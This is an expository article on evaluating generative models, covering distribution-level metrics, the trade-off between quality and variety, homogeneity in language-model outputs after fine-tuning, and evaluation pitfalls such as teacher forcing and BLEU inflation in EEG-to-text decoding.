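Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the best judge needs only two numbers for each output, its probability under the human distribution and its probability under the model. Their practical score, HUSE, replaces the human probability with the average of 20 people's ratings of how typical a sentence is. On Reddit comments, these ratings correlated with the logarithm of a sentence's frequency (r = 0.92). But evaluating 100 human sentences and 100 model sentences takes 4,000 ratings. HUSE also needs the model's probabilities, which GANs don't provide.

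A poor approximation can even rank real data below a model's output. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, examined a common way of estimating log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to real data. The method places a small blur around each generated image and measures how well the blurs cover real test images. Real handwritten digits scored 243, while a trivial model that picked at random from 10,000 stored averages of similar digits scored 313.

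### Why complete measures disagree about imperfect models

Even with unlimited data and exact computation, different measures can select very different models unless a perfect one is among the candidates, as Theis and colleagues point out. They demonstrated this by fitting a single bell-shaped cloud of points to data that formed several groups. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence spread the cloud over all the groups and the empty space between them. Minimising MMD, the kernel distance, placed the cloud on one group and left the others uncovered.

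A small calculation shows why. Suppose half the real texts are weather reports and half are recipes. A narrow model writes only weather reports. A messy model writes 20% weather reports, 20% recipes and 60% gibberish. Apart from that, the weather reports and recipes are distributed exactly like the real ones. The KL divergence from the real distribution P to a model Q is

KL = Σ P × ln(P/Q)

The forward KL divergence is infinite for the narrow model, which gives recipes a probability of zero, and ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 for the messy one. The total variation distance reverses this ranking, at 0.50 for the narrow model and 0.60 for the messy one. Both measures are zero only for a perfect model.

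Either ranking can be right, depending on how the model is used. A person reading the outputs would probably choose the narrow model, but a program that uses the model to compress texts needs the messy one because it has to be able to encode recipes.

Log-likelihood and L* can disagree sharply. Theis and colleagues describe a mixture that draws from an excellent image model 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. Its log-likelihood is at most ln 100, or 4.61, below that of the excellent model. Log-likelihoods can differ by thousands between models of even small images, so by this measure the mixture is almost as good as the excellent model. But its L* would be about 0.01 even if the excellent model were perfect, provided the noise never looked like a real image.

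Language models have the same problem with perplexity, which measures how surprised a model is by real text and, on a fixed test set, ranks models by their log-likelihood. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show that it can favour the less accurate of two models. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right a fraction a of the time and always has confidence c in its answer. Then

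log-perplexity = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

Lower scores are better. A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence scores 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time with 99% confidence scores 0.70, because the score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The first model is better for someone who needs trustworthy probabilities, and the second for someone who only reads the answers.

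How much this matters in practice depends on the models. When Franca and Tong compared 12 trained text generators on six distances from real web text, four different generators came first on at least one. But the six distances also represented the texts differently, and for these generators the choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of distance. MAUVE, the Fréchet distance, MMD and a fourth distance ranked the generators almost identically when they all used the same encoder, while changing the encoder moved one generator from second place to ninth.

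### Distances that include the input

Including the inputs in the distance is a more practical way to catch shuffled outputs. DeVries and colleagues multiply each input's embedding by a weight α, join it to the output's embedding, and compute the Fréchet distance between the real and generated pairs. In their test with swapped inputs, this joint distance rose when the input was an outline or bounding box that showed where the shape should be. It correctly stayed level when the input only named the shape, because the swapped images still matched their labels.

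They present the joint distance as a way to choose one model when separate scores disagree. On the shoe task, BicycleGAN had the best FID, Pix2pix came closest to the correct images and MUNIT had the most variety. BicycleGAN also had the best joint distance. But the evaluator still has to choose α, which sets how much a mismatch with the input counts, and when α is 0 the joint distance is the same as FID.

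Soloveitchik and colleagues instead compare the distributions of real and generated outputs for each input, then average over the inputs. They prove that the joint distance approaches this conditional distance as the weight on the inputs grows without limit. In the four-sentence example, each input has one reference and one output, so the conditional distance is the average squared difference between their word counts. For the shifted system, it is (6 + 4 + 6 + 6)/4 = 5.5 instead of 0. The scores stay at 3.5 for the constant system, 8.0 for random words and 0 for the perfect system.

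In practice, both methods use only means and covariances, so neither can detect every error. If the positions of the two switches are the input and the state of the light is the output, a generator that is wrong every time still has joint and conditional distances of 0.

When each input has several references, an evaluator can compare small sets of texts. *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (Chan, Ni and colleagues, 2022) does this for captions. The method takes two captions written by people and one by the model, or the reverse, and measures the three distances between them with an existing metric such as METEOR. If people and the model write the same range of captions, the distance between the two captions from the same source is equally likely to be the shortest, the middle or the longest. The score adds up how far the observed share of each outcome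 is from one third. A model that repeats one caption does badly, because the distance between two copies is always the shortest.

The captioning model VLP scored higher than its rival CLIPcap on ordinary METEOR. VLP also scored higher on the new measure when the models sampled cautiously, but CLIPcap did when they sampled more freely. Chan and colleagues note that few datasets outside image and video description have several references per input. They also did not compare the new measure with human judgments because, they argue, people are poor at judging the distance between two distributions. The reversal is therefore evidence that the measure responds to the range of captions, but not that people would find CLIPcap's captions more useful.

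## Mode collapse and the real trade-off between quality and variety

CLIPcap overtook VLP only when both captioning models sampled more freely, so which model looked better depended on a setting that any user can change. Such settings usually trade quality for variety.

A trade-off between quality and variety exists when a particular generator can produce better outputs only by producing less varied ones. This is a property of the generator, and a better one may avoid it. A disagreement between metrics does not imply such a trade-off. In the four-sentence example, content recall and the Fréchet distance gave better scores to different broken systems, but the perfect system had the best possible value on both.

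Mode collapse is the extreme case. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, notes that researchers use the term loosely for language models. It often means only that a model's answers to one prompt are very alike. It then matters what those answers are compared with, which may be people's answers or the same model's answers from earlier in training.

### Why an average favours one answer

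Let s(x, y) be the score of output y for input x, and p(y|x) the probability that the system produces it. For each input,

Σ p(y|x) × s(x, y) ≤ max s(x, y)

because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. A system that always gives the highest-scoring output for each input therefore gets the highest possible average. This holds for any item-level score, and Franca and Tong's result for unconditional generation is the special case with no input.

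A system that always gives the most common answer can score higher than one that imitates people perfectly. Suppose that, when asked to name a fruit, 40% of people say "apple", 35% "banana" and 25% "cherry", and an output scores 1 if it matches the answer of a randomly chosen person and 0 otherwise. A system that always says "apple" scores 0.40 on average. A system that answers in the same proportions as people scores 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or about 0.35.

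The inequality still allows a system to add variety without losing quality when several outputs tie for the best score, because the system can spread its answers among them. Real generators face a trade-off mainly because they can't identify exactly which of their less probable outputs are good.

### Temperature

Temperature is the simplest way to move a language model between quality and variety. At temperature T, the sampler raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and divides by the total:

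new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature of 2 gives about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most likely word approaches 1.

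If the third word would spoil the sentence and the same choice comes up 20 times in a row, the chance of avoiding that word every time is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, at temperature 1 and about 64% at temperature 0.5. But lowering the temperature also reduces the second word's share of the acceptable choices from a third to a fifth, even though that word is good. This happens because the formula uses only how probable a word is, and good words can be improbable too.

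*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) gives samples from a language model trained on news. At temperature 2, the grammar breaks down. At 1, the sentences are mostly grammatical but wander, and at 0.7 they read like news. At 0, the model writes the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

Sharpening each word's probabilities gives a different result from sharpening the probabilities of whole texts. Suppose 60% of texts begin with "The" and continue in ten equally likely ways, while 40% begin with "A" and continue in only one way. At temperature 0.5, applied word by word, "The" begins 69% of texts. Squaring the probabilities of the eleven whole texts instead reduces its share to 18%, because the one text that begins with "A" is more probable than any other. Caccia and colleagues found that methods closer to whole-text sharpening gave a slightly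 better trade-off, but those methods were too slow or could be adjusted only in large steps.

Even mild sharpening adds up if models train on one another's output. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia, used it to write continuations of articles, fine-tuned a fresh copy on those, and repeated this for nine rounds. At temperature 0.9, a score for variety within each document fell from 87.8 to 25.1 (human text scored 88.8). If every copy matched the distribution of its training text exactly, ten rounds of sampling at 0.9 would turn probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.005.

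Without sharpening, GPT-2 had the opposite problem. After nine rounds, its variety score was 99.8 and its self-BLEU was 6.8, compared with 42.9 for human text, so its output looked more varied than human writing on both measures. But its MAUVE score, which is 100 for human text, had fallen from 90.2 to 7.2. A second model, SmolLM2, still had a MAUVE score of 83.8 after the same treatment, so the damage depends on the model. Researchers call this gradual decline "model collapse". It is easily confused with mode collapse, but it can occur while variety scores rise, as it did here.

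### The text GANs

In 2017 and 2018 many researchers built GANs to write text. An ordinary language model learns to predict each word from real preceding words, but when it writes, it continues from its own words, including any mistakes. A GAN trains on its own output, so researchers hoped it would write better. According to Caccia and colleagues, most of the papers that followed SeqGAN, the first well-known text GAN, evaluated only quality.

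A common test used artificial text from a fixed network, so the probability of each generated text under that network could be computed. The score was the average negative log-probability, so lower was better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, and the best of four published GANs scored 6.91. An ordinary language model scored 9.40 at temperature 1, worse than all the GANs, but 5.50 at temperature 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001, where it writes practically the same sequence every time. The language model went from last place to first without further training because the test averaged the scores of individual texts, so a model could get the best score by repeating a single output.

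Semeniuta and colleagues tested whether the usual metrics could detect lost variety. They sampled real sentences from fewer and fewer topics in MultiNLI, a collection of sentences labelled by topic, while the references still covered every topic. The Fréchet distance rose sharply as topics disappeared, with each of three encoders, but BLEU and self-BLEU did not detect the loss. BLEU failed because real sentences match the references about equally well whatever their topic. Self-BLEU probably failed because different sentences on the same topic rarely share many runs of four words.

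*Mark-Evaluate* (Mordido and Meinel, 2020) repeated the test with BERT embeddings, and the Fréchet distance again detected the loss. The paper also reported nearest-neighbour precision, which should stay constant when every sentence is real. It shifted by about 0.4 when only one topic remained, so a change in precision doesn't always mean that quality has changed.

The Fréchet distance wasn't better at everything. BLEU reacted more strongly when Semeniuta and colleagues swapped words within sentences. Mordido and Meinel's embeddings did detect swapped words, which suggests that the encoder caused the Fréchet distance's weaker reaction.

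Semeniuta and colleagues then compared trained models. They tuned each model, retrained it seven times with the best settings, and asked people to rate 200 of its sentences for grammar and clarity. The table gives averages for an ordinary language model and two GANs, with standard deviations for the human ratings.

| Measure | Language model | SeqGAN-reinforce | Conv-LSTM GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (higher is better) | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.197 |
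| Human rating, 1 to 5 | 3.37 ± 0.08 | 3.49 ± 0.22 | 1.4 ± 0.1 |
| Different 4-grams | 43,500 | 34,900 | 35,000 |
| Self-BLEU-4 (lower is more varied) | 0.210 | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 0.273 | 0.316 | 1.464 |

The convolutional GAN (Conv-LSTM) was worse than the language model on every measure, so it shows no trade-off between quality and variety. One of its sentences begins "a young woman is sitting on a into into". Yet the two models' BLEU scores barely differed. Two other GANs scored higher than the language model on BLEU (0.213 and 0.219), although people rated them much lower (2.78 and 2.47).

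SeqGAN-reinforce does appear to trade variety for quality. It scored better than the language model on both measures of quality, but worse on both measures of variety and on the Fréchet distance. The gain in human ratings is uncertain because the spreads overlap, while the difference in Fréchet distance is several times the variation between runs. Both results fit a model whose output has become slightly more concentrated on likely words, an effect that a lower temperature could also have produced.

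### Comparing curves instead of points

Suppose model A scores 0.6 for quality and 0.5 for variety, and model B scores 0.5 and 0.6. Neither is better on both measures, so these scores don't show which model is better. But an evaluator can lower B's temperature until its variety is also 0.5. If B's quality is then 0.7, B is better at that level of variety, and A's higher quality score in the first comparison was due only to its lower variety. If B's quality is instead 0.55, A is better at that level, though B could still be better for someone who wants more variety.

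In what they call a temperature sweep, Caccia and colleagues generate text from each model at several temperatures and plot quality against variety, which gives each model a curve. On news text, the language model had higher quality than the GANs at every level of variety they compared. At temperature 0.8, for example, it had a BLEU-5 of 0.32 and a self-BLEU-5 of 0.41 (lower means more varied), while LeakGAN had 0.27 and 0.51. SeqGAN was more varied, with a self-BLEU of 0.27, but its BLEU was only 0.09.

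The comparison favoured the GANs in one respect, since Caccia and colleagues tried 300 configurations of their own GAN and only 50 of the language model. The best GANs were those that changed least after ordinary language-model training, and variety dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Much of the apparent progress in quality may therefore have come from moving along the trade-off curve towards less variety. Several of the older GANs had only a single published point each, so a sweep might have improved their results somewhat.

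A curve of quality against variety can mislead if the scores on its axes are poor measures. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca et al., 2019) reports scores for a 5-gram model, which chooses each word based only on the four words before it. Its BLEU-5 was 20.67 out of 100, almost the same as the 20.73 of real training text, and its self-BLEU was slightly better, at 19.73 against 20.73. A plot of BLEU against self-BLEU would place the model beside real news, even though its sentences were very poor. BLEU-5 checks runs of up to five words, which are what a 5-gram model reproduces.

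Caccia and colleagues had the same problem. When they adjusted their language model until its BLEU matched that of real text, the sentences made little sense. Getting consistently good sentences meant lowering the temperature until BLEU-5 was twice that of real text. They therefore repeated the temperature sweep with two other scores. The first measures how probable the generated text is under a language model trained on real text. The second measures how well a language model trained on the generated text predicts real text, which it does badly if the generated text lacked variety. The ordinary language model again scored better, although scores based on language models may favour it.

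### How varied are current language models?

Few people now use GANs to write text, but chatbots have raised the question of variety again. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts that should have many good answers, sampling ten answers to each at temperature 1. They counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs made this judgment, and it agreed with people on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the main text, or 71% according to an appendix, so the counts of different answers are approximate.

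On average, GPT-4o gave 2.88 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five answers printed in the paper, while eight of the researchers each named a different car.

Smaller models were usually more varied than larger ones in the same family. Gemma 2 gave 5.66 different answers in its smallest version and 3.03 in its largest. However, these counts include bad answers, so Zhang and colleagues also computed a utility score that combines variety with quality:

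utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale up to 10, and the sum skips any answer equivalent to an earlier one. The chance that the user asks for another answer each time is p, set to 0.8. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.24, so the single-output argument doesn't apply to this score. The most varied model, Llama 3.2-1B, gave 6.74 different answers but had a utility of only 2.81, compared with 4.63 for the smallest Gemma and 3.27 for GPT-4o.

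In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models also give similar answers. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8. Between pairs of different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical nine-word motto for a social media page.

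For comparison, answers to different prompts had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs were above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs were above 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Some excess similarity therefore remains, since pairs above 0.8 were two to three times as common as among answers expressing different ideas, but the comparison with unrelated prompts made the excess look much larger.

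In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two main visual clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original study's answers and found a river in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. They conclude that the answers have one dominant idea and a long tail of rare ones. This describes the answers better, but they are still hardly varied, so the dispute is narrower than it seems.

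Neither study measured how people would answer the same prompts, and "time is a river" is a very old human metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of the replies. *NoveltyBench* has a human baseline, but its eight participants all worked or studied at one institution. Their answers were still more varied than those of most of the models, and a wider group's answers would probably have been more varied again. This is fairly good evidence that these models were narrower than a group of people on the *NoveltyBench* prompts. It is unknown how much narrower today's models are, since the tested models date from 2024 and early 2025.

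### Where the variety goes

After its initial training on a large body of text, a language model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers, and then preference training, where it learns to give answers that people prefer. Either stage can reduce the variety of the model's answers.

One common kind of preference training gives each answer a reward r, estimated from people's choices, and adjusts the model to increase its average reward. That average is an item-level score, so nothing in it encourages more than one answer per prompt. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, equal to a number β times the KL divergence from the new model to the starting one. The best possible result is then

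new p(y) ∝ old p(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

If all answers had equal rewards, nothing would change. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence of a typicality bias, which means that people tend to prefer the answer that the starting model found more probable, even when both are equally correct. Suppose this bias adds α × ln(old p) to the reward of equally good answers. The formula becomes

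new p(y) ∝ old p(y)^(1 + α/β)

This is the temperature formula applied to whole answers. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the probabilities of three equally good answers change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Preference training can therefore reduce variety without improving quality.

The content of the training examples matters too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

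Studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites an experiment by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, the answers to each of 40% to 79% of the questions in one test set all had the same meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two models that went through the same sequence of stages. The Think model lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, while the Instruct model lost most of its variety in preference training. A third model, RL-Zero, skipped both stages and learned directly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. It kept a median of 94% of the starting model's variety. The loss seems to depend on the data and the method, and it isn't an unavoidable result of making a model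 more useful.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect of fine-tuning six models on Alpaca, a popular set of instructions and answers. They had a language model rate the quality of the outputs from 0 to 5. The table gives the results for one of the models, OLMo-2-13B, which had only been pretrained before this. Self-BLEU ranges from 0 to 100, and lower values mean more variety.

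| Fine-tuning method | Short stories: self-BLEU | Short stories: quality | Small prompts: self-BLEU | Small prompts: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised quality but made the outputs much more repetitive. The same happened with the other models, except that Qwen-3-8B became slightly less repetitive on short stories. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute this exception to the model's earlier training. Some of the lost variety may have had no value, since the models wrote less coherently before fine-tuning and incoherent text scores well for variety on self-BLEU.

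Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that standard fine-tuning inherently reduces variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* concludes that fine-tuning has no inherent bias toward more or less variety, and that it can bring a model with too much or too little closer to the right amount. The two findings are compatible because Klypa and Cherednichenko compare a model with itself before fine-tuning, whereas the other paper compares it with the data it is supposed to imitate. A model that starts out too varied can therefore lose variety and end up closer to that data.

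### Getting variety back

The easiest remedies change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues left the earlier answers in the conversation and asked three models for a different answer each time. All three then roughly matched the variety of the eight people, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro exceeded the people's utility score. Rephrasing the question, or telling the model in advance to give unique answers, helped only a little.

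*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related method called verbalized sampling. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The single-output argument suggests why this could work. Even a model that always gives its one best output will supply five jokes if that output is a list of five. However, the stated probabilities may be inaccurate, and the list may still leave out whole kinds of joke.

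A gain in measured variety isn't always a gain in ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of a request for a metaphor, on 12 topics and 15 models. The best one, which asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, more than tripled a measure of how many independent directions the embeddings vary in, from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which wasn't statistically significant. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't assign to any idea also roughly doubled, so the true number of ideas is uncertain.

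Other remedies change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several, including Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on varied valid answers, and DivPO, which favours rare, high-quality answers when selecting examples for preference training. Selecting for both quality and rarity addresses a weakness of temperature, which affects rare answers in the same way whether they are good or bad.

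TOFU, Klypa and Cherednichenko's method, changes the loss function used in fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the probability of each word in the example answer with a force proportional to 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability. TOFU first sharpens the probabilities, as a low temperature would. If the example word has a probability of 0.6 and the alternatives have 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 raises the 0.6 to 0.78, so the force falls from 0.40 to 0.22. This weakens the push toward extreme confidence. TOFU also gives less weight to words that the model already predicts well, so rare patterns in the examples get relatively more.

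On short stories, the TOFU version of OLMo-2-13B was as varied as the original model and much better in quality. On small prompts, it recovered about three-quarters of the variety that ordinary fine-tuning had lost, and its quality was 0.2 lower. It also gave more distinct answers on *NoveltyBench* than models trained with the other methods tested there. The λ-PR method, which ignores example words that the model already predicts well enough, produced the most varied text, but the text was too poor to be useful.

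Each of these results is only one point on a curve that trades quality against variety, though, and the sharpening in TOFU is closely related to temperature. The scores in the table can't show whether TOFU improved the trade-off or only moved the model along the same curve. To find out, an evaluator would raise the temperature of the ordinary fine-tuned model until its self-BLEU matched TOFU's, then compare the quality of the two models' outputs.

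Results on mathematics show why a user might accept lower average quality. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never solves the second, while another solves each problem 40% of the time. The first model has the higher average success rate, 50% against 40%. But with ten attempts at each problem, the second has a 99% chance of solving any given one, while the first still solves only half of them. Klypa and Cherednichenko measured both quantities on the GSM8K collection of school maths problems, using a 7-billion-parameter maths model from the Qwen family. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, TOFU raised the share of problems solved at least once from 81.7% to 88.0% but lowered the average success rate of a single attempt from 60.1% to 46.8%. TOFU therefore suits someone who can check the answers and keep a correct one, while ordinary fine-tuning suits someone who gets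 only one attempt. On MinervaMath, a harder set, TOFU raised the share solved at least once from 30.9% to 38.6%, and the average success rate fell only from 15.1% to 14.7%.

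## A worked case from decoding text from brain recordings

Some researchers are trying to turn recordings of brain activity into text, mainly to help people who have lost the ability to speak. The systems that work well so far rely on implanted electrodes. Electroencephalography (EEG) avoids surgery by using electrodes on the scalp, but its signal is much weaker. EEG decoders are a useful test of the field's evaluation scores because one has collapsed completely, giving the same sentence for every input, and still beats newer systems on some scores.

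The usual task is to recover a sentence from the EEG of a person reading it. Most studies use a collection of recordings called ZuCo. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the field, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, that ZuCo contains EEG and eye-tracking data from 12 people who read 1,107 English sentences and 18 people who read 739. The sentences come from movie reviews and Wikipedia articles, many of them biographies.

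A typical decoder has an encoder, which turns the recording into embeddings, and a pretrained language model, which turns the embeddings into a sentence. The language model can produce fluent sentences about politicians or movies without using the recording, so it is hard to tell how much of the output comes from the brain.

### Teacher forcing

A language model normally predicts each word from the words it has already written. Under teacher forcing, it receives the correct preceding words from the reference instead. This is a standard way to train a model, but in a test it reveals much of the answer. If the reference is "She was born in New York", the model receives "She was born in New" and only has to predict "York". A real user's decoder couldn't receive the correct preceding words, because nobody else knows what the user wants to say.

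Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, pointed out that earlier studies had used teacher forcing in their tests. They re-evaluated Wang and Ji's 2022 decoder, which used the language model BART. Its BLEU-1 score was 39.31% with teacher forcing and 13.69% without it.

Even the higher score didn't come from readable text. For a sentence about Joseph H. Ball, an American politician, the forced output began "was. Smith (born 23, 18" and ended "was an American actor". A model can easily guess "American" after "was an" in a collection full of biographies.

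### The noise-input control

Jo and colleagues also replaced the EEG with random numbers in training, testing or both. The table gives BLEU-1 scores as percentages for BART and T5, another language model.

| Trained on | Tested on | BART, forced | BART, not forced | T5, not forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 | 16.64 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 | 15.42 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 | 15.95 |
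| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 | 15.54 |

A model trained on noise can't learn how recordings relate to sentences, so its score measures what the language model can achieve using only the training text and, with teacher forcing, the correct preceding words. BART did no better with real recordings than with noise. T5 did about one point better with real recordings, and half a point better on another selection of ZuCo data. Each set-up has only one score, so differences this small could be chance.

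Equal BLEU scores don't prove that a model ignores its input, because BLEU might miss a weak connection between input and output. The outputs are further evidence that it does. For a lukewarm movie review, the BART model trained on EEG wrote about a man elected to the House of Representatives in 1946. Without teacher forcing, its sentences often began "He was", whatever the person had been reading.

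Yang and colleagues recommend that a noise comparison keep the language model, the timing information and the test procedure the same, and use sentences that were not in the training data. Testing on new people isn't enough, because they may have read the same sentences as the people in the training data, and a model could then score well by repeating memorised text.

### SemKey and the BLEU trap

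In March 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced a decoder called SemKey, which works without teacher forcing. It first uses the EEG to predict four properties of the sentence: its topic (biography and facts, or movie review), whether its sentiment is neutral, its length, and its surprisal (how unpredictable the words are). It then puts these predictions into a prompt for a language model, which also receives embeddings of the recording.

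They compared SemKey with Wang and Ji's older model and with GLIM, a 2025 decoder that also works without teacher forcing. Besides recall, diversity and distance, they measured N-way retrieval accuracy, which embeds each output with its reference and N − 1 other references as distractors. An output counts as correct if its own reference is the most similar to it. Chance accuracy is 1/N, and a model that always produces the same output scores at chance because its output carries no information about which reference is correct.

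| Measure | Older model, forced | Older model | GLIM | SemKey | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1, % | 40.12 | 22.01 | 26.32 | 21.30 | 100 |
| Content recall, % | 16.92 | 2.04 | 1.24 | 2.71 | 100 |
| Two-way retrieval, % | 95.66 | 50.00 | 66.83 | 72.29 | 99.49 |
| 24-way retrieval, % | 68.48 | 4.17 | 10.74 | 16.24 | 89.85 |
| Opening entropy, bits | 6.06 | 0.00 | 2.18 | 6.21 | 6.35 |
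| Self-BLEU, % | 78.39 | 100 | 90.86 | 52.08 | 49.38 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.76 | 1.65 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Without teacher forcing, the older model gave every input the same sentence. Its self-BLEU is therefore 100%, its opening entropy is zero and its retrieval is at chance. Yet it beat GLIM on content recall and SemKey on BLEU-1. (In Jo and colleagues' tests, the sentences differed after "He was", so how far the model collapses may depend on how the evaluator runs it. They used settings that discourage repetition.)

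For the three systems tested without teacher forcing, the BLEU-1 scores in the table include matches with machine-written paraphrases of each reference as well as with the original. The paraphrases often begin with "The movie" or "He was", so systems that use the same stock openings score higher. When Wang and colleagues removed the paraphrases, BLEU-1 fell to 7.84% for GLIM, 8.98% for SemKey and 11.90% for the older model, which ignores its input but now ranked first.

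A system can get a competitive BLEU score by matching common words and templates without recovering the meaning, which Wang and colleagues call the "BLEU trap". They also deleted common openings from both GLIM's outputs and the references, and its BLEU-1 score fell from 7.84% to 6.10%. Common openings therefore explain only part of GLIM's score against the original references.

Yang and colleagues reach the same conclusion, noting that the system with the best BLEU-1 performs at chance on retrieval. They quote the published scores without rerunning the systems, so their paper supports the interpretation but doesn't replicate the result.

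The paraphrases did help in training. Without them, SemKey's 24-way retrieval fell from 16.2% to 8.7%. Paraphrases can teach a decoder that different wordings have the same meaning and still be bad references if too many use the same template.

The teacher-forced model has the best BLEU-1, recall and retrieval scores of any system in the table. Retrieval exposed the constant output, but it can't detect that a model was given the correct preceding words. The teacher-forced model's Fréchet distance is worse than GLIM's, which Wang and colleagues attribute to long meaningless endings such as "ggg,". Those endings are a separate fault from the leaked words, and if the model had stopped at the right place, it might have scored well on every measure in the table. The noise control does detect the leak, because teacher-forced BLEU scores were just as high without any brain data.

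### Replacing the recordings with noise

Wang and colleagues ran their own noise test on all three systems. The older model's scores didn't change. GLIM's content recall fell from 1.24% to 0.56%, while its opening entropy rose from 2.18 to 5.65 bits, much closer to the human value of 6.35. An evaluator who looked only at opening entropy would conclude that GLIM worked better without a brain recording.

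SemKey's recall fell to 0.04%, and its output became the gibberish described earlier, with an opening entropy of 11.08 bits instead of 6.21. The maximum for the 2,227 test recordings is 11.12 bits, so nearly every output began with a different pair of words.

This breakdown does not prove that SemKey strictly depends on the brain signal, although Wang and colleagues take it as proof. Judging by their description of the test, the noise replaced the embeddings that reach the language model, so the model received numbers unlike any it had seen in training. A network can fail on unfamiliar input even if its usual input contains little useful information. Jo and colleagues avoided this problem by also training models on noise.

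A second test, in which they mixed noise into SemKey's embeddings gradually, is more informative.

| Share of noise | 24-way retrieval, % | Content recall, % | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.24 | 2.71 | 0.26 |
| 25% | 16.08 | 2.52 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 11.13 | 2.09 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 7.19 | 1.25 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 4.17 | 0.04 | 1.27 |

At 50% noise, SemKey had lost about 40% of its advantage over chance in 24-way retrieval, but its Fréchet distance had hardly changed. As a collection, the outputs still looked realistic, even though they matched their own references less often. Content recall was by then about the same as the older model's 2.04%.

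The best evidence that SemKey uses its input is that its retrieval is above chance with real recordings. GLIM's retrieval is also above chance with real recordings, and its recall halved when it received noise. Wang and colleagues' results show that GLIM only partly neglects the signal, though they accuse it of "signal neglect".

### How much does SemKey recover?

Excluding the teacher-forced model, SemKey has the best score in the table on every metric except BLEU-1. But Wang and colleagues designed both SemKey and the panel of metrics. SemKey's training also includes an objective that brings each recording's embedding closer to that of its sentence, which is similar to what retrieval measures. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but a win on tests chosen by someone else would be more convincing.

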